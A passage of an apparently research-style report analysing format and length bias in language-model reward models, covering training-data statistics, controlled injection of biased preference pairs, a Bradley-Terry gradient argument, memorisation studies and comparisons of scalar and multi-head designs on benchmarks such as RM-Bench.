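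Training data appears to matter even more. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B are both scalar models built on an 8B version of Llama 3.1, but the older one has a rate of 46.8% for formatting and the newer one 20.4%. The developers rebuilt the training data between the two versions. Zhou and colleagues credit the improvement to the larger and cleaner dataset, though they didn't test this, and the developers may also have changed other parts of the training. The V2 model built on Qwen3 has a rate of 22.2%, so changing the base model made little difference.

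Better general judgment doesn't explain the improvement. The newer Skywork model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 are scalar models of the same size and family, and both judged 82.2% of the original formatting pairs correctly. But the Skywork model's rate is 20.4%, while the other model's is 35.2%.

The first study contains a similar case, OffsetBias, which has the same design as FsfairX and started from its weights. Further training on different data moved the six win rates by an average of 15 points. The win rate for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while the win rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. The win rate for affirmative openings fell from 59.5% to 30.5%, reversing a mild preference for them.

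Other evidence in the first study suggests that design matters too. FsfairX and the pairwise model both use Llama 3 8B, and their win rates for bold are similar, at 95.5% and 97%. For emojis, however, FsfairX has a win rate of 15% and the pairwise model 70.5%. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues note that the dataset used to train FsfairX, with 700,000 preference pairs, has also been used to train pairwise preference models. If this pairwise model is one of them, the two models share the same data and base model, so the 55-point difference for emojis would have to come from the design or from details of the training procedure.

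Zephyr's low mean distance is weaker evidence that implicit rewards resist format bias, because Zephyr is the only one of the seven models that uses Mistral 7B, and its training data, a version of UltraFeedback, relied on separate grades for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Other chat models trained with DPO vary widely. On RM-Bench, Liu, Yao and colleagues measured 86.9% on Easy and 37.7% on Hard for Tulu-2-DPO-13B, a difference of +49 points in favour of richer style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% and 69.4%, a difference of −12 points.

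### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of design, researchers would train every design from the same base model on the same preference pairs, tune each with equal effort, and test them on the same minimal pairs. They would repeat the training several times, since two runs of the same design can differ. They would also need more than one dataset and base model, in case the effect of design depends on either.

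This is difficult because the designs need different things. ArmoRM's heads, for example, need grades that ordinary preference pairs don't contain, and a generative critic may need a base model that already reasons before it answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the source of JudgeBiasBench's pairs, built its scalar models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. An attempt to build a generative model from the same base failed, so the paper used a 49B reasoning model instead. Its scalar and generative models therefore differ in base model as well as design.

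The effect of a training method can also depend on the base model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared reward models trained on human grades with reward models trained on preference labels for the same responses. The models trained on grades were much more accurate, but the advantage was far smaller with stronger base models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two training sets didn't match exactly, because the preference version left out pairs that the annotators couldn't tell apart. If format bias also depends on the base model, the result of a well-controlled comparison on one base model may not hold for another.

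While developing a method to reduce bias, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as both a generative judge and a scalar model, using preference pairs from the same source. This is close to a matched test of the two designs. Before they added bias-reducing data, the overall bias sensitivity rate was 20.7% for the generative judge and 33.3% for the scalar model.

The two averages don't cover the same biases. The generative judge was tested on twelve, but three of them, including position bias, don't apply to the scalar model. This difference can't explain the whole gap. The three extra biases make up 1,500 of the 4,504 test cases, so even if the generative judge had a rate of zero on all three, its average over the other nine would be 31.0%.

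A bigger problem is that the generative judge, unlike the scalar model, was also trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o. The averages also pool all the biases, so they don't show how much the two models differ on formatting. Changing the data had a larger effect than changing the design in this experiment. When Zhou and colleagues added examples that target the biases, without changing the loss, the scalar model's rate fell from 33.3% to 14.4%.

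Razin and colleagues ran a much cleaner comparison, but it measured accuracy, not format bias. They trained scalar reward models and implicit rewards from the same six language models, with the same data (UltraFeedback) and loss, and repeated each run three times. They tested both designs on new pairs and on versions of those pairs that GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. The scalar models averaged 75.2% on the original pairs and 66.5% on the altered ones, compared with 64.6% and 60.2% for the implicit rewards. On mathematics and code, the implicit rewards did better, with 72.0% against 62.1% for the scalar models.

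Only the design differed, so these results confirm that design alone can change how a reward model scores responses. But they don't show which design favours formatting more, because Razin and colleagues reworded both responses in each pair. A test of format bias would add formatting to only one.

Liu, Yao and colleagues compared the same two designs using Tulu 2.5 models, testing a scalar model and a DPO model trained on each of four preference datasets. The DPO model had the higher average accuracy on RM-Bench for every dataset, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Razin and colleagues found the opposite on ordinary chat. The choice of dataset mattered at least as much as the design, since the scalar models' averages ranged from 52.2% to 60.1%.

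These averages combine Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy, so they can hide format bias. A model that scores 90% on Easy and 30% on Hard has the same average as one that scores 60% on both, if their Normal scores are equal. Comparing Easy with Hard accuracy for these eight models would show whether scalar and implicit rewards respond differently to style when the training data is the same.

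## How does the bias get in through the training data?

In preference datasets, bold text and lists appear slightly more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. A reward model trained on such pairs can end up preferring the formatted version almost every time. This fits the Skywork and OffsetBias cases, where developers kept the design but changed the data, and the bias changed.

### Formatting in chosen and rejected responses

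Zhang, Xiong and colleagues counted formatting patterns in four collections of preference pairs. RLHFlow-Preference is a cleaned mixture of open datasets, and FsfairX was trained on it. LMSYS-Arena contains votes by people who compared the answers of two chatbots. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares many models' answers with a single set of GPT-4 answers. GPT-4 also labels UltraFeedback, where it gives each response separate grades and the response with the higher average counts as chosen.

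Each cell gives the figure for chosen responses, then for rejected ones. Except for length, each figure is the percentage of responses that contain the pattern.

| Dataset (pairs) | Labeller | Length in words | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference (700,000) | mixed | 167 / 140 | 2.40 / 1.74 | 14.99 / 10.77 | 0.49 / 0.61 | 15.41 / 15.93 | 2.15 / 1.89 | 5.58 / 5.19 |
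| LMSYS-Arena (49,865) | people | 192 / 160 | 7.61 / 4.54 | 38.84 / 31.67 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 18.52 / 15.77 | 1.20 / 1.08 | 7.30 / 6.45 |
| AlpacaEval (169,927) | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 42.76 / 16.78 | 61.73 / 49.96 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 23.34 / 21.84 | 1.58 / 1.32 | 10.08 / 9.11 |
| UltraFeedback (61,135) | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 3.15 / 2.62 | 34.52 / 27.88 | 1.08 / 1.00 | 22.50 / 23.96 | 3.17 / 2.32 | 10.94 / 11.73 |

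In all four, the chosen responses are longer and more often contain bold text, lists and links. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and people share most of these preferences and that GPT-4's are typically stronger. Bold text, for example, is 2.5 times as common in chosen as in rejected responses in AlpacaEval, and 1.7 times as common in the human votes. For lists, the ratio is about 1.2 in both. For exclamation marks, people have a stronger preference than GPT-4.

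AlpacaEval is also a poor basis for comparing GPT-4 with people. It has only 805 prompts, so each reference answer appears in about 210 pairs. If these answers use a lot of bold and usually win on quality, bold will be more common among the chosen responses even if the judge ignores formatting.

The paper's figures also show that people slightly prefer emojis and links, although its text says they don't share GPT-4's preference for them. The differences are about 55 and 60 responses, roughly two standard errors each, so they could be due to chance. The claim is probably left over from the 2024 version, which reported emojis in 0.073% of the responses people chose. The later figure is 0.73%, so the earlier one looks like a misplaced decimal point.

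### From counts to win rates

If reward models learn their format bias from these counts, a model's win rates should follow the counts in its own training data, as they do for FsfairX. The ratio in this table, which is not in the paper, is a pattern's frequency in the chosen responses of RLHFlow-Preference divided by its frequency in the rejected ones.

| Pattern | Ratio, chosen to rejected | FsfairX win rate (%) |
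|---|---|---|
| Lists | 1.39 | 68.5 |
| Bold | 1.38 | 95.5 |
| Links | 1.14 | 64.5 |
| Affirmative opening | 1.08 | 59.5 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.97 | 28.5 |
| Emojis | 0.80 | 15 |

FsfairX favours the four patterns that are more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and disfavours the two that are less common. Ranking the patterns by the model's preference gives the same order as ranking them by their ratios in the data, except that lists and bold, whose ratios are almost equal, swap places. This explains the model's odd bias against emojis, which are slightly rarer in the responses that labellers chose.

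The counts of each format in the training data can't be the only influence on the direction of a model's bias, because some of Zephyr's preferences ran against them. Its preference for links matches its training data, UltraFeedback, but its preference for exclamation marks doesn't, although Zhang, Xiong and colleagues describe both as consistent with the data. Exclamation marks are less common in UltraFeedback's chosen responses than in its rejected ones, yet Zephyr preferred them in 72% of pairs. Bold and emojis are more common in the chosen responses, and Zephyr preferred responses without them.

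### The same pattern for length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how often the longer response was preferred in three datasets. It was preferred 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people judged long answers to questions; 59.6% in Stack, where the labels come from upvotes on a technical forum; and 63.1% in RLCD, where a language model wrote one good response and one deliberately worse one.

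They then trained a scalar reward model on each dataset and had it score sets of eight responses to the same prompt. The correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. These correlations aren't directly comparable with the percentages, but they can be roughly converted. If lengths and scores were normally distributed, the longer of two responses would score higher about 76% of the time for WebGPT, 69% for Stack and 73% for RLCD. On this estimate, all three reward models favour the longer response more often than their labels do.

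One reason is that the reward models learned little besides length. The WebGPT model agreed with the labels on 61.5% of new pairs, only about six points better than always picking the longer response. Singhal and colleagues also tracked the score gap for each training pair. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the model scored the two responses about the same. When the gap was larger, the longer response usually scored higher, including in pairs the model ranked wrongly.

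To test whether the data imbalance was the cause, they removed pairs until longer responses were chosen no more often than shorter ones at every size of length difference. The correlation fell to −0.13 for WebGPT and −0.09 for Stack, but only to 0.62 for RLCD. The imbalance therefore seems to explain the correlation in WebGPT and Stack, while RLCD's good responses must have had other features that go with length. Wang, Donoway and Murfet draw on these results when they describe such biases as produced jointly by the training data and the learning process.

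### Adding biased pairs on purpose

The evidence so far compares datasets that differ in many ways. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, in which they added a known amount of bias to the data and kept everything else the same:

1. They took pairs of responses from UltraFeedback whose average grades differed by more than 1.0, which gave 71,600 pairs.
2. They deleted every sample that contained the pattern under study, either bold or lists.
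3. They generated new minimal pairs and labelled the version with the pattern as chosen.
4. They added a small number of these pairs to the base and trained a scalar reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one pass through the data.
5. They measured its win rates on the 200 minimal pairs for each pattern.

| Biased pairs added | Bold win rate (%) | List win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5 | 51 |
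| 0.14% | 61 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66 | 74 |
| 0.70% | 88 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5 |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists | 83 | 80 |

Adding bold pairs equal to 0.7% of the training data, at most about 500 pairs, raised the win rate for bold by 30.5 points. The same share of list pairs raised the win rate for lists by 26.5 points. Even the smallest number of list pairs, about 100, had a clear effect, but sampling error could explain most of the change from the two smaller amounts of bold pairs. The combined run used twice as many list pairs as bold pairs because bold tended to dominate when the numbers were equal.

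The paper calls the 57.5% preference for bold with no added pairs a significant bias, and concludes that deleting every sample with a pattern does not fully remove the preference for it. But with 200 test pairs, 57.5% is only about two standard errors from 50%, and it comes from a single training run. If the effect is real, it may come from the starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. That model used bold in 54% of its own answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, so it may have associated bold with good answers before reward training began.

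The added pairs and the test pairs were also made in the same way, so a bias learned from the added pairs shows up easily in the test. But the design, the starting model and the loss stayed the same, so the rise in the win rates must come from the data.

### Why so few pairs are enough

The Bradley-Terry loss explains why a few hundred pairs can have such a large effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Anything the two responses have in common cancels out, so the model can learn only from what differs.

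Suppose that a reward model's score has just two parts, one for content and one for formatting:

r = a × q + b × f

Here q is the quality of the content, f is 1 for a formatted response and 0 for a plain one, and a and b are the weights that training adjusts. Write Δ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The loss for the pair is −log σ(Δ), and its gradients are:

∂loss/∂a = −(1 − σ(Δ)) × (q of chosen − q of rejected)

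∂loss/∂b = −(1 − σ(Δ)) × (f of chosen − f of rejected)

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to its gradient. At the start, a and b are both zero, so σ(Δ) is 0.5. If "better" means a difference of 1 in q, the pairs push the weights as follows:

| Pair | Push on a | Push on b |
|---|---|---|
| chosen response is better, same formatting | +0.5 | 0 |
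| same content, only the chosen response is formatted | 0 | +0.5 |
| chosen response is better, and only it is formatted | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| chosen response is better, but only the rejected one is formatted | +0.5 | −0.5 |

When only the formatting differs, a has no effect on the loss. The loss starts at 0.69 and can only be lowered by raising b. At b = 2, it is 0.13. More generally, if two responses match in the features that matter, the reward gap between them depends only on their spurious features. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a paper on spurious correlations in preference training, uses this same property.

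Pairs with equal formatting do not shift b, however many there are. In the injection experiment, the base data had no samples with bold text, so the added pairs were the only evidence about bold, and they all favoured it. Their share of the whole dataset, 0.7%, is therefore a poor measure of their influence.

What matters is how evenly the pairs that differ in formatting are split. Suppose that a share p of the pairs that differ only in formatting favour the formatted response. The pushes on b balance when

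p × (1 − σ(b)) = (1 − p) × σ(b)

which gives σ(b) = p, or b = log(p / (1 − p)). If p is 0.56, b settles at about 0.24. If p is 1, as with the injected pairs, b never settles and keeps growing until training stops.

A mild preference for formatted responses in the data can produce a very high win rate without any fault in the training. If the formatted response wins 56% of the time in the data, the correct b is 0.24, yet that b gives a win rate of 100% on perfectly matched pairs. FsfairX's 95.5% win rate for bold is therefore weak evidence that training exaggerated the preference in its data. The length correlations of Singhal and colleagues are better evidence, because they compare the effect of length with everything else that affects the score.

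A real network's response to bold varies from text to text, whereas the simple model has a single weight for formatting. That variation is why the win rates rose gradually as biased pairs were added instead of jumping to 100%. The simple model also treats all formats alike, so it can't explain why 100 pairs were enough for lists but not for bold.

### Learning the exceptions by heart

Ordinary preference data contains many pairs in which the plainer or shorter response won, and these should hold the bias down. A study of memorisation suggests one reason why they may not do so very well. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured what a reward model gains from having seen a particular pair in training:

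counterfactual memorisation = P(correct | pair in the training data) − P(correct | pair held out)

If a model gives the right preference a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair but 0.4 without it, the memorisation score is 0.5. A score near zero means the model would have judged the pair about equally well, or badly, from what it learned elsewhere.

To estimate both probabilities, they trained a scalar reward model, built on the small language model Llama-3.2-1B, 25 times on different subsets of the same data. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and held out for 5. They did this for two datasets of human preferences. PRISM has 57,900 pairs, with responses from 21 language models, and Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs, with responses from one. They then described the difference between the two responses in each pair with 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether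 the response complied with the request. A second model predicted the probabilities from these features and from information about the users and conversations. They used SHAP, a standard attribution method, to estimate how much each input contributed to the predictions.

Including a pair in the training data helped most when people had a strong preference between the two responses. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, because a good reward model should handle obvious cases with general rules and save memorisation for difficult ones. For PRISM, part of the effect may come from the loss, which included a term for the strength of the user's preference, but the result was similar for Community Alignment, whose loss had no such term. The models also picked up facts about how the datasets were made. In PRISM, for example, which language model had written a response was one of the strongest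 predictors of the reward model's judgment.

Length and compliance, by contrast, mattered more for pairs the model had not seen. In PRISM, the contribution of length and complexity averaged 0.15 for pairs in the training data and 0.36 for held-out pairs. In Community Alignment, it averaged 0.10 and 0.20. Full compliance with the request contributed 0.07 and 0.13 in PRISM. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models apply rules such as "longer is better" to new pairs and memorise the training pairs that break them. In PRISM, the pairs with high memorisation scores include many in which the user chose a very brief answer, sometimes a single word.

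A bias could survive training on pairs that contradict it. The loss gradient for each pair is scaled by 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. This factor is 0.73 if the rejected response scores 1 point higher and 0.27 if the chosen one does, so exceptions to the model's general rule produce larger gradients. But a large network can lower the loss on an exception either by weakening the rule or by learning something peculiar to that pair. If it does the latter, it will still apply the rule to every new response.

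The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Five held-out runs per pair give noisy estimates, and the attributions are associations, not causes. The models were trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on new pairs was best with one, and the extra passes probably increased memorisation. A smaller repeat with a 3B model gave similar results, but much larger reward models could differ. The length effect has a clear direction only in PRISM. In Community Alignment, held-out pairs were somewhat easier to judge correctly when the chosen response had more words, but slightly harder when it had more sentences.

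None of the 84 features measures Markdown or lists, so the study has a figure for length bias but not for format bias. Formatting appeared only in a separate analysis of recurring differences between the responses, which didn't use a fixed list of features. In Community Alignment, several of the most common differences were between bulleted lists and continuous prose. These differences were especially prominent in pairs that the models tended to misjudge even after training on those pairs.

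## How do scalar and multi-head reward models turn formatting into score?

The network inside a scalar reward model can pick up formatting at any layer, but formatting reaches the score only through the linear head. The head multiplies the final hidden state h by a fixed set of weights u, so the score gap between responses A and B to the same prompt is:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = u · (h(x, A) − h(x, B))

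The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The responses in a minimal pair differ only in formatting, so the difference between their hidden states is the effect of the formatting. The score stays the same only if that effect is orthogonal to u, meaning that the products add up to zero. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require this. If formatted responses win slightly more often in the training pairs, the loss falls when u and the formatting effect point partly the same way.

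### A head with two weights

The hidden state of an 8B Llama model has 4,096 numbers, but this invented example uses two to show the geometry. Correctness moves the hidden state by (1, 0), and formatting moves it by (0.6, 0.8). The two directions overlap, as they might in a network trained on many answers that were both good and formatted. The four heads in the table have the same overall size and differ only in direction.

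| Head u | Points for correctness | Points for formatting | Correct plain answer minus wrong formatted answer | Correct formatted answer minus wrong plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| (1.6, −1.2) | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| (1.2, −1.6) | 1.2 | −0.56 | 1.76 | 0.64 |

With the head (1.2, 1.6), formatting outweighs correctness, so a wrong formatted answer beats a correct plain one. The head (2, 0) points along the correctness direction, but it still gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points for formatting because the two directions overlap. To ignore formatting, the head has to turn away from correctness to (1.6, −1.2), which lowers the reward for correctness from 2.0 to 1.6. The head (1.2, −1.6) turns too far and penalises formatting, so a correct formatted answer beats a wrong plain one by only 0.64, a 65% preference.

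Nadaf (2026) estimated such angles in real models using *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the inside of reward models. The angles are given as cosines, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the head had a cosine of 0.32 with a direction for verbosity and 0.29 with one for helpfulness. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so chance doesn't explain either figure. But the directions are rough. The head also had cosines of 0.26 with confidence and 0.25 with hedging, which ought to be opposites, so the directions probably share some other component. Nadaf tested formatting on only two pairs, too few to support a conclusion.

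The evidence for length is better. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell long-winded solutions from concise ones using only a reward model's final hidden state. For four recent reward models, the classifier ranked a random long-winded solution above a random concise one at least 99.6% of the time. After they removed the direction the classifier used, a new classifier did so 51% to 77% of the time, where 50% is chance. These models therefore encode length mostly along one direction, which is why researchers have tried to project it out of trained reward models. The head determines whether that direction raises or lowers the score.

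### An audit of five scalar models

In the same paper, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Fein and colleagues audited how length affects the scores of five scalar models. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, because a solution can be short or long and still be right. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then rewrote each correct solution at greater length without changing the answer, and these longer versions averaged 477 words.

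Each reward model scored two versions of the correct solution and one incorrect solution. Its accuracy is how often it preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one. A model with no length bias should be equally accurate with either version of the correct solution.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution (%) | Accuracy, verbose correct solution (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
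| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant, 2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

The older DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. Its 83.7% accuracy when only the correct solutions were lengthened came from a preference for longer solutions. The model would probably have chosen the incorrect solutions if those had been longer, but the test did not include that case.

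The four newer models have the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues connect this to the models' training data, which the developers had curated to remove the preference for length. The curation could have gone too far, though nobody has shown that it did. In the simple model of training from the previous section, if the longer response wins only 45% of the pairs that differ only in length, the weight on length settles at log(0.45 / 0.55), or about −0.2.

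Part of the drop may be justified, because a 477-word solution to a problem that needs 171 words is worse for most readers, and an 8B model may have introduced mistakes while padding it. The newer models showed almost no length bias among ordinary solutions. When Fein and colleagues had a small language model write 64 solutions to each problem, the correlation between length and score within each problem averaged between −0.02 and +0.03 for the newer models, compared with +0.30 for DeBERTa. The penalty therefore seems to apply more to heavy padding than to length in general.

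The direction of the bias can also change with the kind of text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 penalised verbose maths more than any other model in the audit, but on JudgeBiasBench 38.2% of its correct verdicts became wrong when length favoured the worse response. A linear head can produce both results because padding a calculation and expanding a chat answer can change the hidden state in different ways, and the same weights can raise the score for one and lower it for the other.

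#### Why overcorrection is also a bias

Bias, as the first section defined it, can run in either direction, so a penalty on long answers can also be a bias. Fein and colleagues allow scores to vary with length overall, but require that length make no difference to the scores of equally correct solutions, so that verbosity alone never leads a reward model to score an incorrect solution above a correct one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 clearly fails this standard, since padding the correct solution lowered its accuracy by 25 points. A policy trained on its scores could learn to leave out steps that a pupil needs.

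Overcorrection is also easy to miss. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a correction of one bias that makes the policy's responses worse, although no other unwanted feature has changed. The paper proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish overcorrection from a successful correction, even if the true quality of every response in the set is known. The policy will later write responses unlike those in the set, and the correction may behave differently on them.

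#### The writing styles of particular language models

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text that resembles the writing of particular language models. They took 4,800 responses to real chatbot prompts and calculated how probable each was under ten language models, adjusting for length. They then compared each language model's figure with the median of the other nine. A figure well above the median means the response is unusually typical of that language model.

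All five reward models gave higher scores to responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Most other correlations were weaker, and their average size was about 0.1. The squared correlation is the share of variation in score rankings associated with the style, which is about 14% for the strongest correlation and 1% for a correlation of 0.1.

These correlations don't hold quality fixed, so text typical of a good language model may score higher because it is better. But quality can't easily explain why reward models disagree. Two of them use an 8B version of Llama 3.1, yet the correlation between a response's score and how typical it was of Llama-2-7B was −0.21 for the Skywork model and 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2. Reward models also don't always favour the language model they were built on. The scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had a correlation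 of 0.06 with the style of Qwen3-8B and 0.17 with that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This test doesn't separate formatting from other parts of a language model's style, such as vocabulary and tone.

### Nineteen heads on one hidden state

ArmoRM's 19 heads each have their own weights wᵢ, but all of them read the same hidden state. Because the weights gᵢ that combine them depend only on the prompt, the whole arrangement reduces, for any one prompt, to a single linear head:

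R(x, y) = u(x) · h(x, y), where u(x) = Σ gᵢ(x) (wᵢ − λᵢ w_verbosity)

This leaves out constants, which cancel when we compare two responses. As in the two-weight example, formatting affects the score unless its trace is orthogonal to u(x). ArmoRM differs from a scalar model in that u(x) can change from prompt to prompt and is a mixture of directions the model learned from separate labels.

The λᵢ terms correct for verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most attribute scores were highly correlated with the verbosity score. Because the gᵢ can't be negative, no choice of them could cancel a tendency that the heads share. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score, choosing λᵢ so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback.

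Suppose a helpfulness score has a correlation of 0.6 with verbosity and the same spread. With ordinary correlation, λ would be 0.6 (Wang, Xiong and colleagues used rank correlation, which works similarly). If padding raises a response's verbosity score by 0.2 and its helpfulness score by 0.12, its corrected helpfulness changes by 0.12 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0. The correction can go too far, since a response that scores 0.2 higher on verbosity because it contains a needed explanation also loses 0.12 points. It also targets only verbosity, so a preference for bold text, which adds no words, can remain almost unchanged.

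Wang, Xiong and colleagues took the underlying network from a scalar reward model that Dong and colleagues had trained from Llama 3 8B. They froze it and trained only the heads and the small network that weights them. The new heads raised the overall score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, from 83.6 to 89.0.

The earlier scalar model appears to be FsfairX. If so, the minimal-pair tests by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same hidden states. The win rates of ArmoRM and FsfairX differ by an average of 22.5 percentage points across the six patterns. The difference is largest for emojis, which win 15% of the time with FsfairX's single head and 55% with ArmoRM's heads. A large part of format bias can therefore depend on the head and the labels used to fit it, even when the rest of the network is the same.

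### Why lists and not bold?

ArmoRM preferred responses with lists 50.5% of the time and responses with bold 98% of the time. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues credit the attributes it scores, which have less to do with formatting than a general preference does. This could explain the result for lists, but the same attributes should then have reduced the preference for bold too.

One possible reason for the difference is that a win rate measures how consistent an effect is. If the score gaps between the two versions roughly follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, a win rate of 98% means that m is about twice s, however small both are. Removing bold deletes some asterisks but leaves every word in place, so its effect on the hidden state may be similar each time. Removing a list also changes the line breaks and how the items are joined, so its effect probably varies more.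 The win rate could then be near 50% even with sizeable gains on some prompts and losses on others, especially as ArmoRM's weights change with the prompt.

Another possible explanation is the frozen network. FsfairX also preferred bold much more consistently than lists. If its training had strongly associated bold with good answers in the hidden state, any head fitted to a measure of quality would tend to reward bold too, while the weaker association with lists could more easily be lost. This doesn't explain the result for emojis, because FsfairX's strong preference against them disappeared in ArmoRM.

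The verbosity correction may explain why ArmoRM disfavours links and affirmative openings, which FsfairX mildly favoured. Both add text, which the correction penalises. Scoring the minimal pairs with each of the 19 heads separately, with and without the correction, would help test all three explanations.

### Are the attribute labels free of format effects?

Splitting a score into attributes helps against format bias only if the labels for those attributes are free of it. Suppose that formatting adds eᵢ to the score from head i, because the people or models who graded that attribute were influenced by formatting. Before any correction for verbosity, the effect on the combined score is:

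Σ gᵢ eᵢ

The combined effect of formatting is a weighted average of its effects on the separate heads. In the first section's example, those were 0.02 for helpfulness, 0 for correctness and 0.05 for coherence. Different weights could put the combined effect anywhere from 0 to 0.05, but it would be 0 only if helpfulness and coherence had zero weight. If every head had gained at least 0.02, the combined effect would have been at least 0.02 under any weights.

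A truthfulness head may still reward formatting even if every label it is trained on is correct. If the hidden state contains little information about whether an answer is true, the head can lower its error by relying on anything that tends to accompany true answers. Lists are one such feature when stronger language models write more of the true answers and also use more lists.

UltraFeedback offers a partial test of whether grading attributes separately reduces format bias. Its grades supply the labels for five of ArmoRM's heads, including truthfulness and helpfulness. In the preference pairs made from these grades, lists are 1.24 times as common in the chosen responses as in the rejected ones. The ratio is 1.23 in the human votes of LMSYS-Arena, which involved no separate attributes, so grading by attribute does not seem to have weakened the association with lists. The attribute grades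 do look less biased toward bold text, with a ratio of 1.20 in UltraFeedback compared with 1.68 in the human votes.

The labels thus appear less biased for bold than for lists, but ArmoRM strongly prefers bold and is neutral on lists. Across all six patterns, the rank correlation between the ratios in UltraFeedback and ArmoRM's win rates is −0.03, so format effects in UltraFeedback's grades can't by themselves explain ArmoRM's uneven bias. Labels may still matter, because the other 14 heads learned from other datasets and the ratios also reflect real differences in quality.

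Attribute labels might help more if they could change the hidden state, which ArmoRM's frozen network prevents. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) jointly trained one network with a scalar head and several attribute heads. They used the scores to choose the best of up to 405 responses, and a larger reward model judged the chosen ones. Averaging the scores of separately trained scalar and attribute models gave worse results than the scalar model alone. Joint training gave the best results, and its scalar head did about as well alone as combined with the attribute heads. The benefit therefore seems to come from a better hidden state. It is unknown whether that state also contains less format bias, because the larger reward model may have had the same bias.

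### Two more multi-head models on RM-Bench

QRM and URM also score attributes separately, but they estimate a distribution for each attribute instead of a single value. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both models and four scalar models on RM-Bench before applying their own method of reducing the bias. All six use an 8B version of Llama 3.1.

| Reward model | Design | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Easy minus Hard (points) |
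|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | scalar | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | scalar | 90.7 | 75.8 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 41.6 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | multi-head | 87.8 | 73.4 | 47.5 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | scalar | 85.5 | 73.3 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | multi-head | 83.9 | 73.7 | 53.7 | 30.2 |

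The Normal scores are all within 2.5 points, so the models are about equally good at identifying the correct response when the styles match. Variation in the last column should therefore mostly reflect how the models respond to style. All six favour the richer style, with an average difference of 35 points for the two multi-head models and 45 for the four scalar ones. The scalar model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained from Gemma 2 9B also has a difference of 45 points.

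This is at most a small advantage for multi-head models. URM's difference is about 4 points smaller than that of the least biased scalar model, and QRM's is within the scalar range. The four scalar models, which share a design, size and family, are up to 23.5 points apart.

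## Does comparing two responses, or writing a critique first, reduce the bias?

Neither method reliably reduces the bias. Judges that compare two responses tend to do better on ordinary pairs, but a stylish bad answer misleads them more often than it misleads judges that score one response at a time. Writing a critique first helps most where the critic can work out the right answer itself, as in mathematics. Most of the experiments tested tone, wordiness or general polish, so there is less evidence on formatting alone.

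### What joint reading changes

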